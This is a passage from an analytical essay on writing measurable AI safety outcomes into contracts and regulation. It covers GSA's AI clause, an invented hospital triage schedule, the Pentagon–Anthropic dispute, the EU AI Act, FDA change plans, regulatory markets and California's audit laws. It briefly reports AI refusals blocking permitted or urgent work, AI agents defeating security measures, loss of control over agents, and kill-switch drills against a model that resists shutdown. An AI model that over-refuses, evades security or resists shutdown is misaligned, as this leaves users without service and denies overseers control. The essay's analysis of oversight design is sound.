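Updates are also a problem, because the assistant that passed the test may not be the one in use a month later. Under GSA's final text, a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the developer decides to withdraw a model, the contractor must give notice within five business days of learning of the decision, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports a seven-calendar-day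 deadline for notice of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance.

Seven days may be too long for the hospital to wait. If an update raises the miss rate to 50 in 1,000 and the vendor reports it a week later, the assistant will already have missed about 12 of the week's 230 or so urgent messages. That is enough to breach the limit for the whole year.

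The hospital also has to re-test the system when the version changes, even if it gets notice. The March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before the old one was withdrawn, and 15 days for a minor one. Thirty days of live messages are too few for a test, so the hospital has to use stored ones. It also needs the right to keep the new version out of service until it passes.

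The hospital needs the logs to count misses. GSA requires a summary of the steps that a system records, available through an audit trail. As MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* points out, this doesn't extend to explaining the model's internal reasoning. The hospital can manage without that explanation, but it needs the time each message arrived, the version that read it, the label it got and the time a nurse opened it. A buyer should ask for such records explicitly. The March draft counted logs as government data, but the final text leaves metadata and logs out of the outputs that the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The vendor must also keep the logs long enough, because nobody can check a limit that runs over twelve months if the vendor deletes them after 90 days.

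Incident reports should cover the harm the objective addresses. GSA requires a report within 72 hours, with daily updates, when a security incident may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A hospital that copied this wording would hear promptly about stolen messages but might not hear that the assistant had marked a stroke patient's message as routine, because nobody had broken in and the data was intact.

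Finally, the contract needs remedies. Without them, the hospital would have to go to court and prove what each missed message had cost. GSA may end a contract for cause, and its final text caps the contractor's liability for wind-down costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the contractor would owe at most $100,000 for these costs, which it can allow for in its price.

GSA may also suspend the model "at any time". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes this because AI tools often behave unexpectedly. But the power isn't tied to any result, so a contractor can meet every target and still lose the work. The June revision had at least linked suspension to performance problems.

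### A schedule for the hospital

The hospital and the vendor could attach the following schedule to a three-year contract. Like the rest of the example, it is invented.

1. **Scope.** The schedule covers English messages from patients' accounts at the existing clinics. It names the versions of the model, its instructions, the backstop and the routing software. All other messages go straight to staff.
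2. **Misses.** The attached scoring rule decides what counts as urgent and what counts as a miss. If the model refuses to process a message, the software sends the message to a nurse, and the 15 minutes keep running.
3. **Test cases.** The hospital supplies past messages, and the verifier picks 5,990 urgent ones at random. Neither the vendor nor the model's developer sees them beforehand or keeps them afterwards.
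4. **Acceptance.** The verifier runs the test once. The assistant passes if the model and the backstop together overlook none of the messages. After a failure, the vendor may try once more on fresh messages at its own expense.
5. **Warranty.** In any twelve months, the vendor's software loses at most 1 urgent message in 12,000, and the model and backstop overlook at most 6. This is a promise about the actual count. The hospital promises that nurses will open at most 3 flagged messages late.
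6. **Monitoring.** Each month, clinicians paid by the hospital read 1,000 random messages marked routine, plus every such message from a patient who reached an emergency department within two days.
7. **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the versions in item 1. The new version must pass the test before it reads live messages. If the old version disappears first, staff sort the messages in the meantime.
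8. **Logs.** Both parties keep the times, labels and version numbers for 18 months and give the verifier access.
9. **Incidents.** A party that finds a miss tells the other within 24 hours, or immediately if a patient may still be in danger.
10. **Disputes.** Either party may challenge a verdict within ten days. Three new clinicians then read the message, one chosen by the hospital, one by the vendor and one by the verifier. Their majority decision is final. Until they decide, the message counts as a miss.
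11. **Remedies.** At 12 misses in twelve months, staff take the sorting back until the assistant passes again. The vendor pays for the extra staff if it has exceeded its share, up to 25% of its annual fee. If the assistant hasn't passed within 90 days, the hospital may end the contract.

The third item costs the most, because the clinicians need about 5,000 hours to find 5,990 urgent messages. Several hospitals could share the cost if their patients write similarly.

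The last item could give more work to nurses who are already too busy. Suppose the vendor causes 6 misses and the nurses open 6 flagged messages late. Because the total is 12, staff take the sorting back even though the vendor kept its promise, and the extra work would probably make the nurses even later. The parties could agree that the hospital first adds a nurse when it has exceeded its own share.

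### A model that the vendor doesn't control

The schedule binds two companies, but the quality of the result depends heavily on a third, the model's developer. The vendor promises at most 6 overlooked messages a year, while the developer can change or retire the model under standard terms that the vendor had to accept. A small vendor is rarely important enough to a large developer to negotiate different terms.

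Suppose the hospital pays the vendor £600,000 a year, so the cap in item 11 is £150,000. The vendor pays the developer £40,000 a year, and the developer's terms limit its liability to that amount. If an update doubles the number of overlooked messages, the vendor may owe the hospital £150,000 but can recover at most £40,000 from the developer. It may recover nothing, because the developer never promised anything about patient messages.

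GSA's March draft put contractors in the same position by making them answer for any company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI system. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that a contractor could be liable for a provider it had no contract with and no realistic way to compel. The draft also prohibited training on government data, while many AI platforms claimed a right in their standard terms to train on customers' data.

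The June revision divided companies in the supply chain into four roles, such as developer and integrator, with a separate clause for each. This helped little where there was no contract to put the clause in. In its comments, PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a federal contractor is using its model.

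GSA dropped the four separate clauses from the final text, which has contractors pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for privacy, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it. It does less for accuracy, because a developer can cause thousands of wrong answers without seeing the data.

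The contractor is still responsible to the government. It must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and it may rely on their existing certificates and their own attestations, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). An attestation can show that a supplier has a procedure for reporting incidents, but it is poor evidence of how often the supplier's model will be wrong in a particular agency.

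The model's developer can fairly easily take on some duties, such as giving notice of updates, keeping old versions available for a fixed period, reporting security incidents and agreeing not to train on patients' messages. It can't sensibly promise a miss rate, because it doesn't control the backstop, the software or the nurses. The vendor has to bear that risk or reduce it.

The vendor can reduce this risk by keeping a second developer's model tested and ready, or by running an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody else can update or withdraw it. With the second option, the vendor has to secure the servers itself, and the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones. The vendor could also exclude the developer's changes from its warranty, but this only moves the risk to the hospital, which has even less influence over the developer.

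A large buyer has more bargaining power. GSA buys for the whole federal government, so developers have good reason to accept terms from it that they would refuse from a hospital. But even GSA softened its demands considerably between March and September, after strong criticism from industry.

### What GSA's final text measures

The table compares the three versions, based on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and accounts by FedScoop, Mondaq and Crowell & Moring.

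| | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI that contractors supply, or use in their work for GSA | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Accuracy and bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the government's "unbiased AI principles" | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
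| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | The same, but it must explain an adverse finding | At any time, on factors that the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Winding-down costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the order |

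Nearly all the numbers in the final text are deadlines, apart from the cap on costs, and none limits how often the model may be wrong. Suppose an agency buys an assistant that answers questions about pensions, and 1 answer in 20 is wrong. The contractor has to prove that it made reasonable efforts, and the government can suspend the assistant, but neither can find out from the text whether 1 in 20 is acceptable. GSA names the subjects of its tests, such as bias and safety, but sets no metric or threshold for any of them.

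GSA uses the same clause in contracts for chatbots, document tools and software agents, and no single error rate would suit them all, but an agency can put a number in its own order. The weak accuracy duty also has an advantage over the one in the June revision. A contractor can't guarantee neutrality on every question, and a strict duty to do so would have left it in breach whenever an official disliked an answer. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

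The text may also change again. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, which let it act quickly, and formal rulemaking with another round of public comments is still to come.

The European Union's model clauses for public buyers leave more room for a numerical limit. The version for high-risk systems, which follows the AI Act, has an annex where the parties set out levels of accuracy and how to measure them. The hospital could write its limit there, but it would still need its own terms on acceptance, payment and liability, which the model clauses leave to the main contract. Model clauses from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency cover both purchases of AI systems and suppliers that use AI while providing another service. GSA's final text generally excludes a contractor's internal use of AI. None of these templates can supply the threshold, since it depends on the harm.

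### When one party's safeguard is another's defect

Suppose the model's developer has installed a safety filter that blocks conversations about methods of suicide. If a patient writes to the hospital that she has taken forty tablets and asks what will happen, the filter stops the assistant from labelling one of the most urgent messages of the day. Item 2 of the schedule sends the message to a nurse, so the parties don't have to agree on whether the refusal was right.

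GSA's March draft was much broader. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies". It didn't require anyone to retrain the model, so the ban applied to filters around the model but not in the same way to refusals the developer had trained into it. A user may be unable to tell which of the two caused a refusal.

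Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* notes that developers often make a model refuse questions it can't answer reliably, so removing those refusals could breach the same draft's requirement to be truthful. The draft also required contractors to warn the government when a change weakened "safety guardrails". GSA evidently valued some guardrails, but the draft had no test for distinguishing them from the ones it prohibited.

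The June revision removed the ban and limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. FedScoop and Legal 500 describe the main requirements of the final text and don't mention the ban's return, so it appears to have been left out. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, so an agency might get a similar result by writing a disputed use into the scope of work, if the contractor agreed.

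The ban resembled a demand the Pentagon had already made of Anthropic, as FedScoop noted when GSA published the draft. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes under a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, which Harris and Cho describe in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The first was fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic didn't consider current models reliable enough and thought using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The second was mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights.

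The talks collapsed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation. For a commander, an unexpected refusal is a failure whatever the reason, and the Pentagon told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It had some evidence that such a refusal might happen. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms.

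Anthropic's point about weapons is partly about the operating domain. "Any lawful purpose" has no useful boundary, so nobody can test a model across all the uses it covers, and a use can be lawful long before a model is good enough for it. If the disagreement were only about reliability, the two sides could in principle settle it with a test and an agreed failure rate. The objection to surveillance is different because it would be stronger if the model worked perfectly. No threshold can resolve that objection, so the parties have to agree on whether to allow the use, or not sign the contract.

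Courts have reached different conclusions on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority held that this law does not require hostile intent and that the Pentagon's fear of an unreliable model was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent.

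The appeals court's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of nearly every developer of a commercial model. Contractors that build on Claude for the Pentagon may have to replace it because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, even if their own products passed every test.

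Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

In the same interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it requested. A list of permitted and excluded tasks, with a few borderline cases decided beforehand, would at least have shown the two sides how much they disagreed about.

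## What regulators and independent verifiers specify

A contract protects the parties who negotiated it, and the hospital's patients were not among them. A regulator can act for the patients through an outcome-based or process-based rule. But some recent AI rules specify neither an outcome nor a process, and leave the company or its auditor to decide what is safe enough.

### The case for fixing results

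Companies usually know more about their products than officials do. A regulator that prescribes a method has to find a good one and then rewrite the rule whenever a better one appears. If it prescribes a result, companies can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, attribute the spread of results-based rules in recent decades to a view that older, more prescriptive regulation holds back efficiency and innovation. The case for prescribing results is stronger for AI than for most industries because methods change so quickly. A rule requiring a word filter behind every model that sorts patient messages could be out of date before it came into force.

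A result can also be easy to check. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of Canada's rules for soft toys. A tester holds the outer fabric at 45 degrees and touches it with a flame. The toy fails if the fabric catches fire within a second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in 7 seconds or less. The manufacturer can use any fabric that passes.

New Zealand's building code of 1992 was much less precise. It replaced detailed construction rules with statements of how a building should perform. Outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could damage the building. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or use another method if they could show it would work. Many built houses with sealed, plaster-like cladding, hardly any roof overhang and untreated timber frames. Water got in through cracks, couldn't drain away and rotted the frames.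 In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

A rule that walls should keep water out is sensible, but an inspector can't tell from a new wall whether it will still be dry in five years. Some inspectors worked for private firms that competed for builders' business. By the time the frames rotted, many developers had wound up the companies that built the houses, so owners and local councils paid much of the bill. The political scientist Peter May argued in 2003 that the building code had given builders flexibility without enough accountability for the result.

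The code specified the harm event, but it didn't require early evidence or impose a consequence that reached the people responsible. A regulator that limited missed messages to 1 in 1,000 could make the same mistake if it required no test before launch and the vendor was a small company with few assets.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for triaging emergency patients, so it would probably cover the hospital's assistant. The article requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" for as long as the system is in use, but doesn't define that level. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the developer to test the system against metrics and thresholds set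 beforehand, but the developer chooses these too. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Since only 2% of the hospital's messages are urgent, a developer could report 98% accuracy for an assistant that marked every message as routine. An authority could argue that 98% is not "appropriate" for triage, but the developer could reply that the Act sets no number. Levy and Perl want their certificate to fill this gap. Requiring developers to state a figure is still useful, because a hospital can check it on its own messages and complain if it is wrong.

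The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Authorities presume that a developer who follows one complies with the legal requirements it covers. The first, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, which includes a developer's procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and assigning responsibility, but it does not set a level of safety.

Separate standards cover risk management and accuracy, and both were unfinished when EN 18286 was published. Once finished, the accuracy standard may only explain how to choose and report a metric, because a single error rate would hardly suit both patient triage and software that ranks job applicants.

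Hadfield and Clark doubt that standards bodies will ever supply the missing numbers. They cite ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company sets its own objectives, such as "fairness", and then assesses and documents its work against them. They call this lack of operational detail a technical deficit.

Hadfield and Clark also see a democratic deficit. In 1836, a private institute could write safety standards for steam boilers because everybody agreed on the goal of preventing explosions on riverboats. People don't agree on how to measure discrimination by hiring software. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public can't easily read the results. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards and had to agree not to share them. In 2024, the EU's highest court held that the public must have free access to European standards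 that EU law relies on.

More openness would show whose interests shaped a standard, but Hadfield and Clark argue that private committees shouldn't be making these choices, even in open meetings.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard, which Hadfield and Clark describe, requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. But developers have to compile the question banks, with at least 500 questions of each kind, so they could choose easy ones. Some of the questions a chatbot must refuse concern political content, and setting a clear number doesn't make refusing them a good objective. Nobody yet knows how the limits affect the quality or cost of Chinese systems.

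### Agreeing on a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can agree on results with manufacturers one product at a time. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, a rule that poorly suits AI software retrained every few months. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without asking again.

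In the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining the software on data from more clinics.
2. A protocol for making the change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the acceptance criteria that the new version has to meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

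If a new version fails its criteria, the manufacturer should not release it. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Suppose the hospital's vendor wanted to retrain its assistant every quarter. The plan could require each version to process 5,990 unseen urgent messages without missing any, as the hospital's contract does. In January, neither the vendor nor the FDA knows how the April version will perform, so neither can adjust the criterion to suit the result.

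The criteria also need a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the plan allows each version to miss up to 0.2 more messages per 1,000 than the version before it. An assistant that starts at 0.5 could reach 1.5 after five updates that each passed. Comparing each version with the original, or with a fixed limit, prevents this.

A change control plan is harder to use when another company makes the underlying model. The vendor has to describe changes in advance, but it can't describe an update that the model's developer hasn't announced. It would have to keep using one version of the model or apply again when that version was no longer available. Officials also have to understand each product well enough to judge its criteria, which is slow and expensive when there are thousands of products.

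### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want to move much of that technical work to private companies while leaving the choice of results to governments. Hadfield also co-wrote the paper with the vase. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy the services they propose. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety.
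2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. It requires every company in the industry to buy the services of one of them. A company can choose its regulator and switch to another.
4. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They may write rules and impose fines, or they may build technology, such as software that searches a car's data for dangerous driving.
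5. The government measures the outcomes among each regulator's clients. If they are poor, it can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence.

The last step is supposed to stop regulators from competing by being lenient. It also gives the government more data than any single company could provide. If one private regulator oversees 40 hospitals like the invented one, they receive 480,000 urgent messages a year between them. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, the government would expect about 480 misses. If the true rate is 1.2 in 1,000, it should see about 576, which is far more than chance would explain. In a single hospital, the same excess is about 14 misses instead of 12, and nobody could distinguish it from bad luck. (The total could still hide one very bad hospital among 39 good ones.)

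Catastrophes are too rare to regulate by counting them. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group license companies that test advanced models. A company would have to justify "high confidence" that people outside governments couldn't use a model it had tested to get better at making such weapons. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and replace the principle with more specific criteria as they learned more. In principle this sets a required result, but in practice the licence would depend on what the experts thought of the company's methods. Hadfield and Clark's scheme is therefore strongest where harms are frequent enough to count.

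Clark and Hadfield compared their proposal with earlier mixes of public and private regulation, including the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies earned fees from the companies whose products they rated. Licensed AI regulators would also take fees from the companies they oversee, so the scheme depends heavily on how the government rewards and punishes the regulators.

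### Keeping private regulators vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled two ways to pay such regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays it unless it misses an unsafe company that it should have caught.

In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. AI companies see how careful their regulator is before they decide whether to develop safely. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some do only under a careful regulator.

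The table shows what a regulator earns under the paper's formulas, in units of the extra cost of being careful. The government's payment is 1.2 units.

| Companies under the regulator | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

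With a bounty, the careless regulator does better in every row. A larger bounty would change the second row but not the third, where a careful regulator deters the behaviour it is paid to catch. The regulator therefore stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. With the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator does better in the third row as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of being careful.

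The next step was a simulation of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, each of which tended to copy more successful peers. It focused on cases where society wants companies to be careful but the companies would rather take the risk. In these cases, almost no regulators ended up careful with bounties, while many, though not all, did with vigilant incentives. Part of the shortfall arises because regulators become complacent when every company is safe anyway, since a careless regulator then earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (first row of the table).

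A government can create a bounty without meaning to. Bova and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks regulators by how many unsafe companies they report. They add that a regulator paid by bounty may exaggerate what it finds.

The vigilant incentive relies on the government finding out about the unsafe companies that a regulator missed. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose it finds out only with probability q. If the payment is g times the extra cost of being careful, a regulator facing companies of the third kind gains from being careful only if

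g × q > 1

If the government pays 1.2 times the extra cost, it has to discover more than five in six of the misses. If it discovers only half, it has to pay more than twice the extra cost. A government that can't monitor AI companies itself therefore can't rely on private regulators to do it, and the paper also says the government needs its own monitoring capacity.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that inspects companies directly and is equally good at detection. Direct inspection deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also punished risk-taking in cases where society would benefit from faster progress, so they prefer the market. This preference is less convincing for harms that fall mainly on outsiders, because they found that excessive regulation matters little once those harms are large enough. The model is not based on data, so it is better evidence about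 which incentives to avoid than about how well a real market would work.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that contain some parts of a regulatory market. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells certain AI audits. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The table draws on the text of both laws, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026), and on a law firm's comparison on Mondaq.

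| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must auditors take part? | Yes, from 1 January 2029 | No |
| Who chooses the audit methods? | The auditor, with reference to published standards | The applicant proposes them, and the agency writes the criteria for designation |
| Main safeguards | Independence rules, a public register, records kept for ten years | Expertise, management of conflicts of interest, a yearly report |
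| Penalty | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation |

Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release on SB 813, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the bill's framework voluntary. Neither law sets a level of safety, so California has licensed verifiers but lacks the first and third steps of Hadfield and Clark's proposed scheme.

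As SB 813 went through the legislature, its focus moved from results towards processes. In an earlier draft, an audit assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and the like. In the enacted text, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. Another draft, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, had an "advanced safety standard" for systems that achieved "demonstrable outcomes", but the enacted text omits this standard.

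An auditor could therefore confirm that the hospital's vendor follows a procedure for testing updates without finding out how many urgent messages the assistant misses. According to Mondaq, an audit report under AB 1405 must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and a company with low standards could do well on this. Designated verifiers also need expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing metrics, so a customer could still hire one to measure a miss rate.

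A verifier may take fees from the company it assesses, but only at market rates and not on terms that depend on the result. A lenient verifier may still attract more clients, and the law doesn't explicitly tie its designation to whether the systems it approves cause harm. The agency must consider poor adherence to standards, false statements, conflicts of interest and doubts about competence. If it noticed that a verifier had repeatedly approved harmful systems, it might revoke the designation because of doubts about the verifier's competence.

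#### What an audit does in court

An audit carries less weight in court under the enacted law than it would have under earlier drafts. An early draft of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified its system. A later version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

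According to an article on Mondaq, courts may count an audit in a company's favour, but an audit could also help someone suing the company. If an auditor warned the hospital's vendor in March that nobody was checking routine messages, and a patient suffered a stroke in June, her lawyer would want that report. A company worried about this may choose not to commission an audit.

The original defence would have given companies a much stronger reason to seek certification. But without a fixed safety standard, it would also have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, leaving injured people to bear the loss. The weaker rule is safer for patients until someone defines what an audit must prove.

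#### The governor's order

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) nine days after signing the laws. The order cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working to defeat security measures. It brings forward the agency's deadline for publishing the verifier criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for the auditor register from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

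The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes to the law, which Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists:

- Verifiers would work inside the laboratories of the most advanced AI companies and audit them regularly.
- Verifiers would check the safety documents that these companies already have to file.
- Advanced models would need a "kill switch", and a verifier would keep checking that it works.
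- The incidents that companies must report would include loss of control over AI agents, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The kill switch is the easiest of these to turn into a measurable result. A rule could require it to stop every running copy of a model within a minute. The verifier could check this with a zero-failure test of unannounced drills, some of which would have to involve a model that resisted being switched off. By contrast, checking a company's safety document may show only that the company followed it.

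### Objections from industry

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage audits of uneven quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill, saying that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements.

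Ellerveld's comparison also supports Bennett's point, since financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that somebody else wrote. But standards may develop faster once there are auditors who need them, and SB 813 requires the agency to bring competing companies' engineers and safety experts together to work on them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards later audit requirements. If she is right, the agency has little time to find standards worth requiring.

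Companies also object to rules that differ from state to state. Hadfield and Clark recount that by mid-2025 nearly all fifty US states had introduced bills on some aspect of AI, which led to attempts to impose a moratorium on state rules. A vendor that had to satisfy fifty regulators could have to pay for fifty audits. A large developer could afford that more easily than a small one, so the rules might protect the biggest companies from competition.

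Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators could hold licences in many places at once, and that governments could recognise tests carried out elsewhere. SB 813 partly does this by directing the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements, provided the reports also satisfy California's. Companies would still have to check for gaps, as Mondaq points out.

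The cost of fragmentation depends on which part of the objective differs. If one state allows 1 late message in 1,000 and another allows 2, companies can check both limits with a single test. A single set of logs can also show how many messages nurses opened within 10, 15 or 20 minutes. But if each state has its own list of urgent symptoms, clinicians may have to reread the messages for each list, and reading them is the slowest part of the test. If states agreed on what to count, they could keep their own limits and still spare companies most of the expense.

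## How shared targets change what each party does

When a hospital and a vendor count the same events, they can argue about one figure instead of two. They still may not work together to improve it, because each party's effort depends on how much of the loss it bears, and because there are usually ways to improve a figure without making anyone safer.

### What one definition settles

Suppose three vendors bid for the hospital's contract. The first advertises 99.8% accuracy, the second a 97% catch rate for urgent messages, and the third 0.2 missed urgent messages per 1,000 messages of any kind. The last two figures equal 30 and 10 misses per 1,000 urgent messages, both far above the limit of 1. The first vendor's figure means 100 errors a month, and any number of them could be urgent messages marked as routine. With an agreed metric, the hospital can ask all three for the same number and then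 compare prices.

With shared targets, the parties also find out early who has to fix what. Suppose a hospital's contract allows nurses to open up to 3 flagged messages late per year. If they open 2 late during a one-month trial, the hospital knows before launch that it needs another night nurse and that a better model won't solve the problem.

### Two firms and one result

Holmström showed in 1982 that parties who share a joint result will generally do too little, however they divide it.

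Suppose the vendor and the hospital are two firms, and each chooses a level of safety effort a, which costs it a²/2. Their joint benefit, such as the lawsuits they avoid, is the sum of their efforts. An extra unit of effort always adds 1 to the benefit and costs about a at level a, so each firm should raise its effort until a = 1. The joint benefit is then 2, each firm's cost is ½, and the total surplus is 1.

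If they split the benefit equally, each firm gets only half of what its own effort adds. It chooses a to maximise

(a + b)/2 − a²/2

where b is the other firm's effort, and it stops at a = ½. The benefit falls to 1, each firm's cost to ⅛, and the surplus to 0.75. Both firms would be better off if both did more, but neither gains by doing more alone. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further.

| Share of the benefit | First firm's effort | Second firm's effort | Total surplus |
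|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best possible result | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More complicated rules for dividing the benefit don't help, as Border (2004) proves in *Moral hazard in teams*, his notes on Holmström's paper. Everyone sees only the total, so nobody knows who caused a shortfall, and the rule has to cut each firm's share by enough to deter that firm. Suppose one of the two firms lowers its effort from 1 to 0.99. It saves about 0.01, and the benefit falls by 0.01. To deter both firms, the rule would have to take 0.01 from each, or 0.02 in total, but the benefit has fallen by only 0.01.

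The loss grows as more firms share the target. If the model's developer joins and the three share equally, each chooses an effort of ⅓, and together they reach 56% of the best possible surplus, compared with 75% for two firms. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) similarly finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when only the joint output is visible.

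#### Charging each firm the full loss

An outsider can restore full effort by charging each firm for the whole loss. Suppose each firm receives the entire benefit minus a fixed 1. If both choose an effort of 1, the benefit is 2, each receives 1, and nothing is left over. If the vendor cuts its effort to ½, the benefit falls to 1.5 and each firm receives ½. The vendor saves 0.375 in costs but receives 0.5 less, so it is worse off. The outsider, which could be a regulator collecting fines, receives the remaining 0.5.

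One drawback is that whoever collects the fines gains from failure. If the vendor stopped working, the outsider would collect 1 and the vendor would be only 0.5 worse off. The outsider could therefore pay the vendor 0.6 to do nothing and keep 0.4. A public regulator would be unlikely to do this, but a private one that was funded by fines might be tempted.

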